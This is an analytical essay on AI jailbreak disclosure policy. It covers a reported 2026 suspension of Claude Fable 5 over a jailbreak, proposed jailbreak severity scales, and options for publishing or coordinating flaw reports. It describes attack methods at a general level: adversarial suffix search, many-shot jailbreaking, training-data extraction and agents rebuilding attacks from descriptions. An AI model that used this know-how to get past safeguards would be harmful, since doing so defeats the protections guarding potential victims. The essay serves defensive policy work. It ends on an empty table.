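An agreement with no end date lets a developer withhold consent indefinitely, so it also removes the pressure that CERT/CC's 45-day deadline put on software vendors to finish a patch. The developer may still act quickly to prevent misuse, and paying $50,000 for a jailbreak suggests that it takes the problem seriously. But outsiders can't check how long a fix took unless the developer publishes the dates of reports and fixes.

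## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show about judging severity?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer because of a jailbreak known only from private reports. The company and the US government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since drafted two such scales, and both include publication as one factor in severity.

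### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed, but the government acted on a different finding. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

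Amazon differed from an ordinary outside finder because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and makes its own models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it closed both models to everyone.

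On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

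### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Much of the public record depends on one side's word:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| A "highly credible trusted partner" reported the jailbreak | The US government, as quoted by CNAS |
| The jailbreak was narrow and unlocked only routine defensive work | Anthropic |
| Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic, from its own tests |
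| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic |
| Government testers agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Anthropic |

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons is second-hand. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic complained at the time that it had received only "verbal evidence". If so, the government expected Anthropic to fix a flaw that the company had only heard described.

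The government still had some reason to worry. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report might have been only the first ones Amazon's researchers tried. If the technique could unlock more of the model's ability, waiting for a full assessment would have given attackers time to use the technique.

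Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, an attacker would gain almost nothing from what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

That doesn't show what else they could have obtained. A model may easily confirm a vulnerability when a tester points it to the right code, but fail to find it in a million lines. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how much help the other models received. Even a fair test on these vulnerabilities would not show whether the same technique could have made Fable 5 find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but the examples it describes aren't enough to establish this.

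Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor also doesn't fit well with its own rules. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is rated low-risk. Developing exploits is rated high-risk, because security professionals and criminals both do it and the model can't easily tell them apart. A demonstration probably adds little danger if a small model can also write it, but it is closer to exploit development than the phrase "routine defensive cybersecurity work" suggests. A jailbreak can therefore give attackers little that is new and still unlock something a developer has good reason to block.

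A jailbreak alone can't explain the government's reaction. CNAS notes that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and nobody restricted exports of that model. Anthropic had also disclosed in Fable 5's model card that the institute had jailbroken it within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. The government may have considered Fable 5's abilities more dangerous than GPT-5.5's, or it may have reacted to who made the report and how Anthropic responded.

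### The fix and the new reporting channel

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that specific technique over 99 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show how well it would stop a different one. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, but the account of its favourable verdict comes from Anthropic's post. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* provides independent evidence on a related question, reporting that none of 1,500 attacks produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. However, the jailbreak in this dispute was apparently narrow, so that test would not have counted it.

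The figure may overstate the fix's effect. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same help. Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the aim was to stop people from using the technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, but it would do little to protect the software in Amazon's examples.

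When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive security reports. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These changes should help people who find jailbreaks but have no contacts at the company. Amazon was already a close partner, though, so the lack of a public channel probably didn't cause the June dispute.

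Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. Someone who reports such a jailbreak through HackerOne may therefore also be informing the government. Officials should then learn of it along with Anthropic's assessment, but they will still need to decide whether to believe that assessment.

### A cost that attack counts miss

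Researchers have studied software flaws by counting attacks before and after publication. In this case the full technique was not published, so the count would have no starting date, and neither Anthropic nor CNAS reports that criminals used it. Such a study might therefore record no harm. But Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days, and even the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back, which used it for defensive security work, went without it for two weeks.

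The earlier formula for harm, H, adds up successful attacks. A fuller account would include the cost of the response:

total cost = H + Ld + F

L is what users lose for each day without the model, d is the number of days, and F is what they lose when the new classifier blocks harmless requests after the model returns. With invented numbers, if a million users each lose $1 a day, they lose $19 million over 19 days. If the classifier then wrongly blocks one more request in 200, and programmers send 10 million a day, it blocks 50,000 more harmless requests every day. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more ordinary coding and debugging but doesn't give a rate.

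Software flaws also have costs that attack counts leave out, such as overtime for the staff who install an urgent patch. But no single company can switch off every copy of a program that runs on its customers' own computers. The provider of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone at once, using the same central control that lets it fix the model for everyone, and a government can order it to do so.

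A suspension can still be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $1 million a day and would prevent $50 million of damage a day if the jailbreak is serious. The suspension is then justified if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 2 per cent. A government with only a trusted partner's warning might reasonably put the chance higher than that on the first day. Once tests show that older models give the same help, the chance may fall below 2 per cent, and each further day would then cost more than it is expected to save. On these assumptions, a faster assessment could have avoided most of the loss even if the initial precaution was right.

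The case also shows a drawback of reporting jailbreaks privately. Keeping the technique confidential may have prevented misuse, but it left outsiders unable to check either side's claims while the model was unavailable.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published the first draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after Fable 5's return. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer adds up four scores to find the level:

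- **Capability gain** is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If many of the answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, the score falls.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
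- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack, once he has it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that gives even an expert hacker new abilities but takes hours of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

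If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level. Scorers can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Amazon's finding added about zero capability, according to Anthropic, which would make it CJS-0 however easy it was to use. The government apparently thought the gain was large or might have been. They therefore disagreed mainly about capability gain, the first of the four scores. Anthropic wrote the scale just after this dispute, and the rule that zero gain means CJS-0 would have supported its position. It still makes sense to compare a jailbreak with existing tools, because close substitutes limit the harm it adds.

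### The Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also scores four components, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives these descriptions of the lowest and highest scores:

| Component | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
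| Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from a skilled person | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rest. The Forum stresses that a zero means companies should handle the jailbreak under their normal policies, not that it is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

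The two drafts are so similar that their agreement is weak evidence that the four factors are the right ones. Anthropic helped found the Forum, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had worked on this framework.

CNAS proposed a different set of factors in June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Three roughly match the industry's: universality, the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks, and diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and in tasks where the model acts by itself. Neither industry draft scores depth separately, but it could matter a lot in hacking, where an attacker needs the jailbreak to keep working through many steps.

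Both industry scales cover only hacking. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon would need another scale, since a single success could be catastrophic.

### One jailbreak before and after publication

A hypothetical jailbreak makes a hosted model find one type of flaw in business software much more reliably than any other available tool. A specialist team needed months to develop it, and using it takes considerable skill. The scores below use the Forum's 0 to 3 range, and the total is a simple sum, as in Anthropic's draft. The intermediate scores are judgements, and the official rating might differ.

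| Situation | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finders report it privately | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| They publish a general description | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| They publish the full prompt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Someone publishes a tool that automates it | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The prompt is public, but a free model now gives the same help | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

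Publishing the prompt adds three points without changing what the model can do. The deployment score stays the same, because it measures how easily an attacker who already has the technique can use it. An automated tool also raises the deployment score, because attackers then need much less skill. In the last row, the prompt is just as public, but attackers no longer gain anything from it.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point multiplies the danger. The formula for harm multiplies capability gain, the number of attempts and their success rate, and adding points on a logarithmic scale has the same effect. But when capability gain is zero, the formula gives zero harm, while the sum still includes the other points. Without a special rule, a famous, easy and versatile jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new would score 9 out of 12, the same as the automated tool. Both drafts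 therefore treat capability gain differently from the other scores.

The three points for publication are still a rough guess. In the software studies, attacks barely changed after some flaws became public and rose enormously after others. A fixed number of points can help a company decide what to fix first, but it can't predict how many people will use a particular jailbreak.

Anthropic's draft also creates an awkward incentive. A technique can score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a company that works strictly by score may fix public jailbreaks first and leave that reporter waiting. She could then get faster attention by publishing. Others may also have the technique even if she keeps it confidential. Barton-Cooper and Pliny, for example, developed similar jailbreaks independently. A safer score would depend mostly on how hard the technique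 is to find, whether or not the first finder keeps quiet.

### Comparison with software scores

The drafts resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much exploiting it would harm the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a class of security problem, organisations need a standard way to discuss severity so they can decide what to deal with first.

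CVSS's basic score has no equivalent of capability gain. A serious flaw in a hospital's server endangers the hospital even if criminals could break into a thousand other hospitals instead. But a jailbroken model is usually a tool for attacking someone else, so it matters whether the attacker has another tool that is just as good.

This makes a jailbreak's score much less stable than a CVSS score. Each new model can reduce the capability gain of every jailbreak on the list, so scores need a date and regular revision. If free models get better at hacking, attackers can do more harm, yet scores may fall because a given jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do.

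The comparison with existing tools also creates a problem when many companies have the same weakness. Suppose ten equally capable models share a jailbreak. Each developer can correctly say that an attacker could use one of the other nine, so the jailbreak scores zero for all ten and nobody has an urgent reason to act. Yet if all ten fixed it, the attacker would lose the capability. The Forum warns that a zero still deserves normal treatment, which helps a little. It would be better to also score a shared weakness against the tools that would remain if every affected company fixed it.

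For software, organisations can also check whether attackers use a flaw. The US agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. That evidence is valuable because technical severity scores have predicted attacks poorly. The new jailbreak scores could easily have the same weakness, since no one has yet compared them with records of misuse.

Evidence of exploitation is harder to get for jailbreaks than for software flaws. An attack on a hospital may reveal which software flaw the criminals used, but not which prompt helped them write their code. Providers can search their own records, but if they confirm no cases, they may simply have missed them. This evidence also arrives too late to prevent the worst attacks. It is therefore better suited to raising a severity score than to lowering one. Anthropic's draft response plan uses evidence this way for the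 most severe jailbreaks. The company will start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming one, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

Kumari reports that Microsoft favours judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. That is sensible after an incident, but before one a developer has to estimate the consequences from what the model can do. The capability-gain score is mainly meant for making that estimate.

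### Who should do the scoring

The developer knows most about its safeguards and can search its records, but a high score may reduce its sales or lead to another suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers already dispute the severity of flaws that outside testers report to them. Finders have the opposite incentive if a higher score brings a larger reward or more attention. A finder that competes with the developer, as Amazon partly does, has additional motives that are hard to separate.

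CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for assessing jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models across the industry, judge the risk and authorise public disclosure. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, and testing many models would directly address that question. But a government that has already ordered a model's withdrawal has an interest in defending its decision.

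Secrecy could make a severity judgement hard to challenge. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed results could guide attackers. But a company can't easily correct a mistaken score without knowing how the testers reached it, and the public can't tell whether the testers treated two companies alike.

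A better arrangement would separate the measurement from the decision about how to respond. Independent testers could give the same hidden set of vulnerabilities to the jailbroken model, to the best tool already available and to a version of the model without safeguards. A simple measure of capability gain, which neither industry draft contains, would be:

g = (J − B) / (U − B)

J is the number of vulnerabilities the jailbroken model finds, B is the number the best available tool finds, and U is the number the unrestricted model finds. Suppose the unrestricted model finds 80 of 100 vulnerabilities and the best available tool finds 40. If the jailbroken model finds 42, g is 5 per cent, and the jailbreak has unlocked little of what the safeguards protect. If the jailbroken model finds 76, g is 90 per cent.

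For Fable 5, testers could have used Mythos 5 to approximate the unrestricted model. They would have had to choose vulnerabilities that none of the models could have seen in training, and give each model the same hints and amount of time. They would also have needed to know Amazon's exact technique and to have permission to use Mythos 5, so the test would have depended on cooperation from Amazon, Anthropic and the government.

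## What should be published, to whom and when?

For most jailbreaks of hosted models, the evidence supports telling every affected developer privately, giving them limited time to build a fix, and then publishing a general description without the prompt. But the evidence is thin, so well-informed people still defend quite different rules. They disagree mainly about whether attackers already have the technique and whether developers will fix a flaw that the public hasn't heard about.

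### Immediate full publication

Some jailbreakers publish working prompts immediately. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre calls the situation "a little bit of the Wild West", partly because people post their methods on X, which puts models and users at risk. Advocates of full disclosure in software argue that secrecy protects nobody if attackers probably have the flaw already, and that publicity may force the company to act.

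The strongest objection to publishing a jailbreak prompt is that it helps criminals within minutes but doesn't help their potential victims, because only the provider can fix a hosted model.

The best-known release of a complete attack on AI models nearly followed this rule. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, along with their code. Their program used open-weight models to search for strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on hosted models, although the success rate ranged from roughly 87 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the companies before publishing. They defended releasing the full method by arguing that it was easy to implement, resembled earlier published work, and could be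 discovered by any determined team.

The companies blocked the strings printed in the paper, but the program could produce new ones, so the warning mostly protected against people who copied the examples. Publication helped defenders, because other researchers soon found that the strings were often easy to detect as gibberish, and the method became a standard test for new defences. We don't know how much it helped criminals, because nobody has published a count of misuse. They may have had little use for the method, since producing the strings took computing power and some skill, while ordinary role-play prompts needed neither.

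### Fixed deadlines

CERT/CC defends its 45-day rule as a compromise between informing the public and giving vendors time. It thinks a shorter deadline wouldn't help, because a large organisation may already struggle to meet 45 days. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a patch, because researchers who see no responsible way to get a flaw published often release it themselves to put pressure on the vendor. CERT/CC shortens the period when attackers are already using a flaw and lengthens it when the fix is hard, such as a change to a core part of an operating system. Retraining a model might also justify a longer period.

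Other deadlines vary widely. A group of open-source security mailing lists accepts an embargo of at most 14 days (Dahlman 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). HiddenLayer, an AI security company, publishes details after 45 days if a vendor doesn't respond. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard asks for an acknowledgement within seven days, and may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC if at least three attempts to reach the vendor over 30 days or more get no reply. These periods are conventions, and there is no good data on how long AI developers need to fix a typical jailbreak.

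The best-known use of a 90-day disclosure deadline for an AI model was in 2023. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. Cattell and colleagues cite this as an example of standard disclosure practice working for an AI flaw.

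By early December, ChatGPT was flagging the published prompt as a possible breach of its terms. This made the attack harder to copy, but the researchers warned that blocking a prompt doesn't remove memorised text from the model. The embargo therefore gave OpenAI time to deal with the exploit, but the underlying vulnerability was much harder to fix. The delay probably did little harm to the people whose details had leaked, since they couldn't have changed the model themselves. Some of the researchers who found the flaw later joined Longpre and more than 30 other researchers in calling for a better reporting system, so one successful embargo evidently hadn't convinced them that existing arrangements were good enough.

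Anyone who sets a deadline for publishing a flaw assumes that the developer can build a fix in time, or that users can protect themselves if it can't. Both assumptions may be false for a universal jailbreak. If the developer misses the deadline, publishing the technique punishes the developer by endangering other people.

One way to reduce this problem is for the finder to disclose at the deadline that the flaw exists, but not how to exploit it. After 45 days, she could publish that she reported a universal jailbreak on 1 March, what the developer replied, and that the jailbreak still works. Customers and regulators could then pressure the developer. Attackers would also learn that the model has a weakness, but they would still have to find it.

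### Publication without the prompt

Barton-Cooper and Gleave defend the rule of publishing only a general description of a flaw, after a fix or a reasonable delay. They point out that software embargoes traditionally lasted a few months and finders could privately tell other affected parties during that time. Their proposed confidentiality terms would therefore let finders tell governments and other developers straight away.

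This rule assumes that turning a general description into a working attack is hard enough to stop most attackers. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, are making that less certain. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes how an agent can reproduce a paper's computational results using only the paper's materials. Hans and Bilionis found that a prompt alone doesn't reliably preserve the agent's progress or check its evidence, so they built a workflow to do both.

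Righetti, Lukosiute and Black raise a similar concern about biosecurity in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. They argue that agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological AI tools. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether leading agents can re-create such tools from limited information, because that affects how much protection developers get from restricting access.

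These studies are about scientific software, so they don't show how well agents can rebuild a jailbreak. A jailbreak may well be easier to rebuild, because it is often text and the agent can test each new version in seconds. But the agent may refuse to help, and a provider may notice hundreds of failed attempts and ban the account. An attacker could avoid both problems by using open-weight models, but then the jailbreak might not work on the hosted model.

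The time during which attackers can use a flaw after publication is roughly:

exposure = F − R, or zero if R is larger

F is the number of days from publication until the developer fixes the flaw, and R is the number of days an attacker needs to build a working attack from what the finder published. In this example with invented numbers, a skilled person needs 21 days to work from a general description, and a coding agent needs two:

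| What attackers have | Fixed before publication | Fixed 14 days after | Fixed 90 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | 0 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| A general description and a skilled person | 0 days | 0 days | 69 days |
| A general description and a coding agent | 0 days | 12 days | 88 days |

If attackers need three weeks to work out the prompt, leaving it out covers a two-week delay in the fix. If an agent needs only two days, leaving it out gains almost nothing, and the finder has to wait for the fix instead. The last column could also represent a second company with the same weakness that takes 90 days to act. So as agents improve, the timing of a description and which developers have already fixed the flaw matter more, and how vague the description is matters less.

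A general description still protects against people who only copy and paste. How much more it protects depends on what is new about the technique. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply with mostly public components, so describing one more combination of them would save an attacker very little work. But the same search found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If somebody breaks those models with a new idea, even a one-sentence summary of it could give away most of the attack. The finder should then describe what the jailbreak unlocked and how reliably, but not how it works.

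Software researchers face this problem too. Dahlman wrote that he had been struggling with the ethics of releasing a proof of concept, although it drew only on issues that others had already disclosed. Each part may be public, but somebody still has to combine them, and an AI agent might do that for anyone who asks.

### Confidential reports

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons require confidentiality and set no date after which the finder may publish. This makes sense if the developer will fix the flaw promptly and nobody else needs to know about it. The main objection is that outsiders can't check whether the developer will fix it promptly, and competitors need to know if the same jailbreak works on their models.

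In September 2025 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published a joint post, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. They welcomed programmes through which outsiders can report jailbreaks, but listed how public those programmes should be as a question for further research. They also left open how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models. This position is more cautious than the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, which suggests that the agencies want finders to publish.

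The agencies also attached conditions. A developer should define clearly what counts as success, deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. Professional Security reports that this advice draws on AISI's experience of judging a competition in which people attacked AI agents, and that the agencies warn that companies without mature security processes may not handle reports properly. The advice is sensible, since a company with hundreds of easily found universal jailbreaks would otherwise pay outsiders to report flaws it already knows about. But a company could also use the advice as an excuse to put off accepting reports, and outsiders most need somewhere to report flaws when a developer's safeguards are weakest.

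Confidentiality also does little good if finders are afraid to report flaws. Longpre says that some people keep flaws secret because they fear losing their accounts or being prosecuted for breaking a company's terms of use. The usual remedy in software is a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. A post on the website of Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, argues that AI developers should make the same promise. Bugcrowd would benefit from more reporting programmes, but the argument is still persuasive because testing a safeguard often requires asking for what the terms of use forbid.

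A finder can also withhold a technique from the public without signing anything. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who has posted other jailbreaks openly, claimed to have a universal technique and decided not to publish it. This kept it from people who could only have copied it. But developers can fix the weakness only if he shares the details with them or they find it themselves, and attackers know from his claim that there may be something to look for. It's also hard to tell what his decision achieved. If no attacks follow, withholding the technique may have worked, the technique may never have been as good as he claimed, or attackers may not have needed it.

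### Alerting every affected developer

Anthropic took a different approach to many-shot jailbreaking, which its own researchers had studied. The attack exploits the long prompts that newer models accept, and it worked on models from several companies. Anthropic briefed other developers privately, then published a paper and a blog post in April 2024. It said that others would probably discover the technique anyway and that it wanted developers and researchers to work on a fix. One of its defences, which screened and changed prompts before they reached the model, cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent in one test.

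Within months, the *Rapid Response* experiment had included many-shot jailbreaking among its six attack strategies, so publishing the technique contributed to research on defences. There is no public record of how quickly the other companies fixed their models, or whether criminals adopted the technique. Anthropic had an advantage over most finders because it already knew whom to contact at the other companies. An independent researcher would need somebody to contact them for her.

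#### What happened when CERT/CC coordinated

On 6 March 2025, CERT/CC began notifying companies about two jailbreaks that worked with nearly the same wording on most of the leading chatbots. It published a general description of both techniques on 25 April in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

| Company | Notice before publication | Published response |
|---|---|---|
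| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 50 days | Called it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability |
| Meta | 38 days | None |
| X | 17 days | None |

CERT/CC also listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but the advisory gives no date for when Microsoft heard about the problem. According to the advisory, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement and lists every other company's status as unknown. Some companies may have fixed the flaw quietly, or told CERT/CC more than it published.

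This case shows that an existing organisation can notify many AI developers and publish on schedule without their approval, but not that coordination produced fixes. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so the case is also weak evidence on whether the same process would be safe for a jailbreak that gives expert help with a weapon. Even a general description of such a jailbreak might be too dangerous to publish if most of the companies hadn't confirmed a fix.

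#### Proposals for a permanent clearinghouse

Several groups want an organisation that does this routinely. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, argues for one. According to the Bugcrowd post, whose author co-wrote the paper, the proposals were standard flaw reports, legal protection for finders, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected and manage the timing of publication. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that such coordination matters more now that one universal jailbreak in a leading model can affect the many products that use it.

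Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give a clearinghouse more duties. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, have outside specialists assess the answers the jailbreaks produce, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also hold shared data for training classifiers. After the embargo, it would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and publish how long developers took to fix each model, which nobody has data on now.

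All of this assumes that developers will take part and act on what they receive, because the clearinghouse couldn't change their models itself. If developers funded it, it might hesitate to criticise them. It would also need a way to settle disputes over whether a reported flaw is real.

Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure for such disputes. Each developer would publish what its model is meant to do and what its known limits are. A finder would submit examples of the model behaving otherwise. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without showing it to the finder. The system would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions, which should reveal when a new version has lost an earlier fix.

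This would prevent a developer from being the only judge of its own flaws, but the developer would still write the rules. Cattell and colleagues would let the developer exclude known problems that it can't or doesn't intend to fix within a year, and many developers would probably exclude jailbreaks. The panel could add uses that have become common, and could recommend publishing a serious problem even if the developer had excluded it. It's unclear whether the panel could make an unwilling developer fix anything.

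#### FLARE-AI

The most developed attempt to build part of this system is FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting AI flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had from seven to 53 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to do so soon, although people who handle reports said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

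FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. In the last case, the site directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material, because even possessing it may be illegal. For other flaws, the site produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, based on the models involved, for the finder to choose from.

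The site launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, acknowledge that it could then deliver reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that contacting a dozen organisations separately can take a day or more, so a working version would save finders a lot of effort. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

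One of its connections is to the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts and an AI incident team at the same institute will review incoming reports and, where warranted, contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public advisories. This gives finders an established coordinator, but the 2025 case showed that an advisory can appear without public confirmation that the models are safe.

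Sending a report to more recipients also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a chance p of leaking it, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 per cent with four developers but 39 per cent with 50 organisations. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, though every recipient still has a copy.

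A finder can reduce the risk further by giving each recipient only what it needs. Developers need the full prompt to test a fix, but a government office that tracks incidents may need only a summary. Incident databases, which FLARE-AI also suggests as recipients, require special care because some make their records public. Sending one of these a working jailbreak before the flaw is fixed could amount to publishing it.

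### Choosing a rule for each kind of flaw

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* concludes from nearly three decades of cases that many disclosure questions have no single right answer. For AI models, the best rule depends mostly on who can fix the flaw and what attackers gain from it.

A narrow jailbreak of one hosted model is the easiest case. The developer can fix it centrally and attackers lose little without it, so strict secrecy after the fix would mainly hinder research. A universal jailbreak deserves more caution because a fix may block the reported prompt but not close variants. Someone other than the developer should therefore test the fix with reworded versions before the finder describes the technique.

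When several providers share a flaw, a reasonable compromise is for the finder to wait, up to a deadline, for the developers whose models would help attackers most to act. Waiting for only one provider isn't enough, and waiting for all of them could let the slowest company block publication forever. If one of those key developers still hasn't acted by the deadline, the finder can publish the dates and the company's response without revealing the method.

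Keeping an attack technique for an open-weight model secret has little value if the technique doesn't transfer to hosted models and attackers can easily use an equally capable uncensored copy. Otherwise, a short embargo gives the companies that host the model time to add safeguards.

Flaws with no known fix are the hardest to judge. Publishing a prompt injection flaw early can help because a business can disconnect its chatbot from email until a better defence exists. If a jailbreak helps people build weapons, potential victims can do little with the details, so the finder should warn the people who can limit access to the model or strengthen other defences. The finder should keep the method private until attackers can get the same help elsewhere or somebody finds a fix.

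When a flaw fits more than one row of the table below, as many do, the finder should normally follow the more cautious advice. Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is a reason to warn people sooner, but rarely to publish the prompt. For flaws involving biological weapons, even a general description may have to wait well beyond an ordinary disclosure deadline, because a single success could be catastrophic.

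| Type of flaw | Who should be told first | What to publish | When | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
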